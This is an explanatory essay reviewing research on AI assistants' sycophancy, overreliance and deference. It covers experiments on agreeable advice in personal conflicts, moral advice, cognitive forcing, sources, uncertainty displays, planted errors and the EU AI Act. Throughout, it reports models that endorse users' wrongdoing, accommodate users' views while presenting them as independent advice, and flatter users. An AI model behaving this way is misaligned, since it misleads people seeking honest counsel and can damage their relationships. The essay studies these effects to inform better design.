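Critical reflection means examining the reasons for one's beliefs, values and decisions. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) quotes the education reformer John Dewey, who described it as "overcoming the inertia that inclines one to accept suggestions at their face value".

Suppose a nurse is thinking of leaving a hospital for a quieter clinic. She can check what the assistant tells her about the salary and pension rules against documents, but she can't look up how to weigh regular sleep against the company of colleagues she has known for ten years. To reflect on that, she might ask herself whether she wants to leave the work or only her manager, or whether she would accept her own reasons if a friend gave them.

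Researchers can measure whether people follow advice about beliefs, values and decisions, whether they consider the other side, and how sure they become, but none of these measures shows that a decision was wrong.

In about 6% of the conversations sampled for Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships, where Claude had only one side of the story. Sycophancy was twice as common when users had pushed back against Claude (18% compared with 9%). A user who pushes back to test the advice may mistake the assistant's agreement for proof that the objection was good.

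These rates can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as its predecessor on relationship questions, in tests built from conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments on agreeable advice come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

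The endorsement is often hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. It did not tell the user "you are right", and its measured tone could easily pass for an impartial opinion.

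Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, people talked with an assistant about a real conflict from their past, and the assistant took one of the same two positions. The table compares people who got the endorsement with those who got the condemnation.

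| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a condemning reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more inclined to use the same source again.

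In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Someone deciding whether to apologise needs to think about how the quarrel looked to the other person, and a reply that leaves this out makes it easier to overlook. Participants often described the endorsing assistant as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

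The comparison has a serious weakness because neither assistant was neutral. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the live conversations, one assistant had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", before the user had described what they did. Condemnation may have shifted people's opinions as much as endorsement did. The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right. If one of them became willing to apologise after undeserved criticism, that would count as the better result in this experiment.

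*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, did include a neutral assistant, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In its experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that agreement alone may do less damage than the table implies.

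Reddit may also be an unfairly strict standard for human advice, since people go there to argue. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, and others decided without any discussion. ChatGPT affirmed the person's inclination in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. But the human advisers rarely challenged anyone either, doing so in 3% of conversations, while ChatGPT never did.

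Participants found ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their decisions didn't differ detectably. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. A four-minute chat about a prize that participants probably wouldn't win is a weak test of how advice affects decisions about marriage or a career, but it shows that people can be very pleased with an adviser without acting differently.

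ChatGPT's recommendations also depended on whom it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers conclude that it accommodated the users' own views. Users who take such advice as an independent second opinion are therefore giving their own views extra weight.

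### Feeling understood

People may choose agreeable assistants because they feel understood rather than because they think the advice is better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with each of three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When choosing which assistant they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often cited its objectivity.

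Feeling understood may reduce reflection by making people stop looking for other opinions. In another of the five studies, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough than those who had talked to the neutral one. The difference was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked to the sycophantic assistant would feel this more strongly about 57% of the time. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant also expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. A person who doesn't talk to someone close to them misses the chance to hear an objection from someone who knows both sides.

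The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Most of them had 12 conversations with one of the assistants, often about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal questions to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral assistant were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

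The same study provides some evidence against the fifth premise. After three weeks, intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, was nearly the same in the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic group was also no more certain of its views. Three weeks is a short time, and humility isn't the same as reflection. But if agreeable advice quickly made people less willing to question themselves, these measures would probably have shown it.

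### Students who use AI routinely

Evidence that reflection declines comes mainly from surveys. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in 2025. The students rated statements about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflection (noticing gaps in their understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

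The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model. This method estimates each habit, which can't be observed directly, from several questionnaire items and simultaneously calculates how strongly the habits are linked. A student one standard deviation above average in routine AI use would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking and 0.21 below in the need to understand.

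Trust was linked to these habits through AI use. More trusting students used AI more (0.64), and students who used it more reported less reflection. Multiplying the two links gives about −0.42 for the link between trust and reflection. The paper reports −0.39, but its plausible range of −0.54 to −0.45 doesn't contain that estimate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Students who enjoyed technology for its own sake, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers also reported less reflection. The study did not measure satisfaction, so these students are its closest match to satisfied users. Choudhuri and colleagues call them more prone to disengaging, but the model shows only that they used AI more and that greater use was linked to less reflection. The study did not test whether the same amount of use affects enthusiasts more than sceptics. Neither seniority nor experience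 with AI made a detectable difference to the links.

These findings rest on students' reports about themselves, collected only once. Students who already disliked working through problems may have taken to AI because it let them avoid doing so, in which case AI didn't change their habits. The same doubt applies to Lee and colleagues' survey of critical thinking at work. Choudhuri and colleagues raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", similar to the loop in which fading skill and less checking reinforce each other, but testing it would require following the same students for years. The student survey was also about coursework, and students who ask ChatGPT for every proof may still think carefully about personal decisions such as whom to marry.

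### Does deference cost autonomy?

Some people object to taking an assistant's advice on personal matters even if the advice is good. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A decision is a person's own to the extent that it rests on reasons the person has examined and accepts.
2. Someone who adopts a recommendation just because an assistant gave it has not examined the reasons for it.
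3. So the decision is less that person's own, even if it turns out well.
4. People need practice to stay good at examining reasons.
5. So people who regularly defer to an assistant also lose some autonomy in the decisions they later make without it.

The first premise is too strong for small matters. Someone who orders the dish a waiter suggests has lost nothing important. The premise is more plausible for serious choices, and *AI as IA* (2025), a philosophical discussion of AI advisers, limits the complaint to these. According to the paper, a person who always deferred on weighty ethical choices, and could only repeat the device's reasons, would arguably have failed to develop an important part of themselves. The fourth premise is factual, and the evidence for it so far consists mostly of correlations like those in the student survey.

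Two imaginary people, Elena and Farid, show why the second premise matters. Each has a friend who borrowed money, lied about why, and has now repaid it and apologised. Each asks an assistant what to do, it recommends forgiveness, and both forgive. Asked why, Elena can say that she once told a similar lie out of shame and that she thinks her friend found it hard to apologise, while Farid can say only that the assistant recommended it.

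Their decisions are equally good so far. But if the friend asks for another loan, Elena can start from the reasons she already has, while Farid has to ask the assistant again. And if the assistant had recommended ending the friendship, Farid would have ended it, whereas Elena would at least have had a reason to object.

An experiment from 2023 suggests that many people behave like Farid when a question is strange enough. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed the answers of 1,269 people who judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing. The table shows how many then thought it right to push.

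| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but the reasons made no detectable difference. Participants could have supplied the missing reasons themselves, since the case for saving five lives is easy to think of. If they did, those reasons must have tended to favour whatever advice they had received. People do respond to reasons, though. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

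Being able to explain a decision is also an imperfect test of reflection. Krügel and colleagues think people may decide first and justify the decision afterwards, and Elena could be repeating the assistant's explanation. Asking her something the assistant never raised, such as whether she would forgive the same lie from her brother, would be more revealing.

The argument also misses much of the problem with sycophancy. Imagine a third person, Greta, who had decided to drop her friend before she asked her assistant, which agreed with her. She hasn't deferred to anyone, and she can defend her decision at length with her own reasons. But she has never examined those reasons, because the assistant gave her no cause to. A user can therefore fail the first premise without deferring, and this is the failure a pleasant assistant seems most likely to encourage.

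### Replies to the argument

People have always deferred to priests, parents and advice columnists, and few would say this robbed them of their autonomy. In the trolley experiment, a "moral advisor" influenced people about as much as ChatGPT did. *AI as IA* concludes that the same considerations of autonomy apply to human and artificial advisers. That seems right for a single piece of advice, but people can consult a chatbot far more often than a priest. Krügel and colleagues argue that chatbots worsen an existing concern by putting advice within easy reach. Another difference is that a friend may ask a month later how things went.

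Choosing to defer can itself be reflective. A man who knows he writes cruel messages when angry might decide to let an assistant judge whether he should send them until the next morning. He has examined his reasons for deferring and knows when he will stop, so the decision is still his in the sense of the first premise. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a related view for subjects that require expertise. It proposes a "total evidence" account of when to defer, and argues that deferring in this way keeps people engaged and so helps preserve their expertise.

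This reply works only if the person has good reason to trust the adviser. On an expert subject, the adviser's record of right and wrong answers can provide that reason. On a question of values, the nearest thing to a record is whether the man is glad the next morning that he didn't send the message, which he has to reflect to find out. Having enjoyed earlier conversations is a much weaker reason, since the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to approve of handing over moral judgments unless doing so had visibly gone badly.

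An assistant can also prompt reflection, and people may like it for doing so. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to find out what 121 people valued, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

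- The first recommended the party, because being there shows care.
- The second also recommended the party, but because it would be good for the person's reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, people most often chose the third type (40%), which shared their values but argued for the other option. The first type was chosen 31% of the time and the second 29%. An assistant like the third adviser could please its users while still giving them reasons to reconsider their choices.

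However, Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured and did not ask what the person would do. A participant who valued friendship highly may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the third adviser was just agreeing with them. The study also recorded which adviser people picked, but not whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

The participants were more reluctant to let an adviser act for them than to ask for advice. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about who could act for them. Even on personal matters, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or making an apology, they were willing to let one of the advisers act for them 63% of the time.

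## Ways to keep people checking and practising

In Park and colleagues' experiment, many people chose an adviser that gave them reasons to think again. Most measures researchers have tried on factual questions are less welcome, and they can fail in two ways. People may keep accepting wrong answers, or they may reject more wrong answers only because they reject more answers overall. To judge a measure, we need to know how many wrong answers people accept, how many right answers they reject, and how they rate the experience.

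### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "time-outs" to stop themselves from acting on a first impression. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it. Others saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

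When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Forcing also seems to have made people slightly less accurate when the advice was right. It helped when the advice was wrong, yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions (57% with forcing and 56% without). The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the advice was right.

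This experiment is only weak evidence that people dislike the designs that work best, though later papers often cite it for that claim. On a five-point scale, people's agreement that they would like to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. That gap could be due to chance, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. The better evidence is a correlation between liking a system more and doing worse when its advice was wrong, which is close to the claim about contented users. However, people who liked the system more were also worse at finding the ingredient when the advice was right, so they may just have been less careful or less skilled at the task.

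Tests with language models have given mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback on the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

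According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group. No version differed significantly from the control group in flawed drafts accepted or in sound drafts rejected. In a second analysis, the assumptions group even had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. The difference between tasks with and without errors is also reversed in that analysis, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

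Users can apparently like extra steps that do little to help them. People who answered both sets of questions rated the questions more helpful than people who answered only one set did, but they were not reliably better at spotting errors than people who answered none.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

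Friction can also take more time than the assistant saves. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and without AI. One awkward chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, and another blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased workload, frustration and time compared with the ordinary chatbot, and each took longer on average than writing without AI. Some people got round the rules, including one who met the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters. Chen and Gero did not measure how many errors people accepted.

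Interrupting people only when they seem careless would be less annoying. Liu and colleagues linked overreliance to habits such as pasting whole replies, and they suggest that software could watch for these habits and step in when they occur. A 30-second pause on each of 100 answers takes 50 minutes, while a pause on ten of them takes five. But careless behaviour doesn't show that an answer is wrong. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, most of the people interrupted will be pasting something correct.

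### Making checks cheaper

Instead of adding friction, which makes answers harder to accept but no easier to check, designers can make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it saves them enough effort.

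In one experiment, a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time told 340 people which of a maze's four exits was correct. For half of them, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no notable difference in the easy and medium ones. People could already solve the easy mazes quickly, so the highlighting saved them little time.

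A language model's explanation of a historical date gives the reader nothing visible to check it against. A false explanation can be as coherent as a true one, making the answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Kim and colleagues found this when they gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. After each answer, people could write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied and wouldn't ask one.

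| The answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Satisfied with wrong answers | Satisfied with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| An explanation | 83% | 22% | 72% | 72% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Both | 77% | 20% | 74% | 87% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted by ten percentage points, did not make them reject more right answers, and raised satisfaction. This is the best counterexample here to the idea that careful users must be less satisfied.

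The last two columns also show that satisfaction tracked accuracy better when people had a way to check the answers. People were equally satisfied with right and wrong answers when they had only an explanation, but were 13 points more satisfied with right answers when they had sources.

These benefits have limits. People opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources. Those sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every citation an assistant gives. When answers had both sources and an explanation, as many real answers do, people accepted 77% of the wrong ones, almost the same share as when answers had neither.

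People were more accurate with the three wrong explanations that contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Software could look for such contradictions and point them out, which would give readers a visible sign of an error.

Making checks quicker also makes more answers worth checking. For the office worker whose assistant is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 1.1 minutes on average. A five-minute check is therefore not worthwhile, but a one-minute check just is, and the assistant can make that possible by linking to the exact line of the table where it found the figure.

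### Warnings and displays of doubt

Many assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a notice with two more elaborate measures. About 400 people answered hard logic questions from the law-school entrance exam, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and a third gave arguments for an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice conflicted with the person's first answer.

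| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice ignored | Ratings compared with plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | Less helpful |
| With unsure words highlighted | 38% | 48% | Less helpful, less accurate, and less reassuring |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% | Less helpful |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. They also seem to have made people ignore more right advice, though those increases could be due to chance. If the increases are real, highlighting would lead people to make worse choices when the assistant is usually right. For example, if the assistant were right in 90% of its disagreements with a user, then at the rates in the table, people would choose correctly between their own view and the assistant's 64% of the time with plain advice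 and 53% of the time with highlighting.

The simple reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between the two kinds of mistake, but it did not do so on a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. People also saw the reminder only a few times. Bo and colleagues expect users to stop noticing a message that never changes, and anyone who uses an assistant every day has seen its standard warning hundreds of times.

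Other evidence on general warnings is discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They also cite work on inoculation, which means warning people about misleading content before they see it. A warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular piece of false AI-generated content. A company that asked its users about trust after such a warning would conclude that the warning had worked.

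People can even rely on more detailed displays of uncertainty instead of checking answers themselves. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw each word shaded to show the model's uncertainty, or a diagram of the claims for and against the answer with a score for each claim. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

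People with the diagram opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and also searched the web less. The paper's figures for clicks aren't fully consistent, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. People with the diagram checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers. Some may have felt that studying the diagram was itself a check. One participant said they didn't verify because the tool had already summarised the key information.

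People checked less when they had the diagram, but they accepted about 52% of wrong answers with or without it, and their overall accuracy was almost the same. Either the diagram was as useful as the web pages they skipped, or neither helped much with such hard questions. Shading the words made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong. Acceptance rose from about 83% to 89% for right answers and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones. None of the displays detectably changed how people rated the system afterwards.

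### Teaching people what counts as a check

Telling people where an assistant tends to fail looks more promising than telling them that it sometimes fails. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A user who knows that an assistant is good at French grammar but bad at local parking rules can focus on checking its answers about parking.

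General confidence about AI seems less useful. In *Examining Computer-Science Students' Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 294 students at a Chinese university about three habits: reading generated code line by line before using it, practising without AI, and deciding in advance not to use AI for some tasks. Students who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI reported more line-by-line reading, but not more of the other two habits. The number of activities students handed over to AI was not clearly linked to any of the three.

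Only the belief that further checking is unnecessary, for example because the code has passed its tests, was associated with less of all three habits. This is nearly true by definition, since people who think checking is pointless will say they do less of it. Still, it suggests teaching programmers that passing a test shows only that the code works for the cases in the test, and having them practise inventing cases that break it.

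Some of the students interviewed said they had another AI model do the checking. This may fail when the second answer repeats the first one's mistake, as it may for the people who questioned Yazan and colleagues' chatbot again. A lesson that only tells students to "verify" will not prevent this, because these students think they are already verifying.

### Keeping in practice

People can keep their skills by doing some of the work themselves. The office worker takes 20 minutes to look up a figure by hand, so doing this for one figure in 20 adds an average of one minute per figure. When the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves a skilled worker 5.25 minutes, but that saving disappears if the skill fades. If this much practice is enough to maintain the skill, it saves several times more time than it takes. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice is enough, and the amount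 surely differs between looking up figures and reading scans.

People who attempt a task before asking for help get practice without a separate exercise, and they have an answer to compare with the assistant's. But this offers little protection against wrong advice when the task is too hard. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, yet those who got plain advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Only 36% of all first answers were right, so participants had good reason to doubt themselves.

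An assistant can also hold back the answer and ask questions. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots replied only with Socratic questions. Afterwards, people remembered about 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot and 88% for writing alone. They also felt much more strongly that the work was their own. Whether they liked being questioned depended on what they needed. One participant found that the questions gave useful directions for thinking. Another, who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it, found them frustrating. A tutoring mode that users can switch on and off would suit both, though the people who most need the practice may leave it off.

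Planted errors give users practice at checking. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have missed one. An assistant could similarly insert an occasional false figure into a report and reveal it before the user sends the report. Shaw and Nave's participants caught twice as many errors, without rejecting more right answers, when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. Planted errors would supply the feedback but not the money.

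Planted errors would also help users estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose a worker catches four of ten planted errors in a month and finds two real ones. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, the worker is catching 40% of both, so there were probably about five real errors and three got through. The worker can then use 40% instead of a guess in the rule for when to check. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and it will be too optimistic if the planted ones are easier to spot.

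The drawbacks are less certain. A user who meets planted errors will think the assistant is wrong more often than it is, and so may reject more correct answers. Many people would also dislike an assistant that sometimes lies to them, even briefly and for their own good, so asking for their consent would make sense.

### Measuring overreliance before release

A company that only collects ratings can't tell whether any of these measures works for its own users. Ibrahim and colleagues argued in September 2025 that developers and researchers should make overreliance one of the main things they measure. Their proposals include controlled studies with planted errors, records of whether people open sources, and follow-up questions days or weeks after someone asks for advice.

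To show that the problem is real, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way. The number of such incidents per year rose as people used AI more. But the reports cover all kinds of AI since 2015, and only some of them were counted as overreliance. The database also misses errors that nobody noticed or reported. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that evidence of harm from language models consists mostly of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measurements.

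A basic test would not be hard for a large company, since companies routinely run A/B tests on far more people than it would need. If people accept 50% of planted errors with the current version of an assistant and 45% with a new one, the company would need about 1,600 volunteers per version, each judging one wrong answer, to detect the difference reliably. It could use a similar number of right answers to check whether the new version also makes people reject more of those.

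Measuring later outcomes is harder. Under one of Ibrahim and colleagues' definitions, a person has overrelied if they followed the assistant and did not get the result they wanted. That would count bad luck as overreliance, such as when someone follows sound interview advice but loses the job to a better candidate. Comparing large groups would solve this, because luck should affect users of both versions of the assistant equally.

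In its post-mortem on the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to hold back a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it. These are reasonable standards, but neither commits the company to measuring or publishing how many wrong answers its users accept.

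### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. It requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such systems too much. The rule does not cover someone asking a general assistant about sesame seedlings or a friend's loan. Even where it applies, awareness may not be enough, because inoculation raised people's scepticism without protecting them from false content.

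Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. This duty has applied since February 2025, and the original text set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and replacing the companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Companies therefore can no longer rely on the original Act's dates and wording to know what they must do.

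Article 50, as Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. Like other general notices, these disclosures don't help anyone tell which answer is wrong.

Liability may do more to change companies' behaviour. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented. These decisions shift the loss from an error onto someone who could have prevented it by checking.

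### Whether companies will adopt what users dislike

A company that competes on satisfaction has a reason to avoid friction. Bo and colleagues' participants gave plain advice the highest ratings, and Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower ratings to the assistant that kept to its position. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' doubts. If one company adds a 30-second wait and its rival doesn't, impatient users can switch within a minute.

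Users like some of the things that help them. Sources led people to accept fewer errors and made them more satisfied, so a company could add them for commercial reasons alone. Chen and Gero's participants found every kind of friction more frustrating, but they also felt more ownership of what they wrote, and some people may value that enough to choose the friction. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days once people complained. Anthropic made Claude less sycophantic on relationship questions, although people tend to rate agreeable advice highly, so companies sometimes act against what immediate ratings would favour.

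Companies competing to satisfy users will probably favour measures that save effort over those that demand it, and may not choose the best version even of those. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were most satisfied with answers that had both sources and an explanation, but they accepted 77% of the wrong answers in that format, compared with 68% when answers had only sources. A company that chose between these two formats by user satisfaction would therefore pick the one in which people accept more wrong answers.

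An organisation that buys an assistant for other people might choose a version that interrupts them to keep them checking and practising, even if they find it more tiresome. A hospital pays for its doctors' mistakes, and a school wants its pupils to pass the exam. People who choose an assistant for themselves would pick that version only if they wanted the interruptions.
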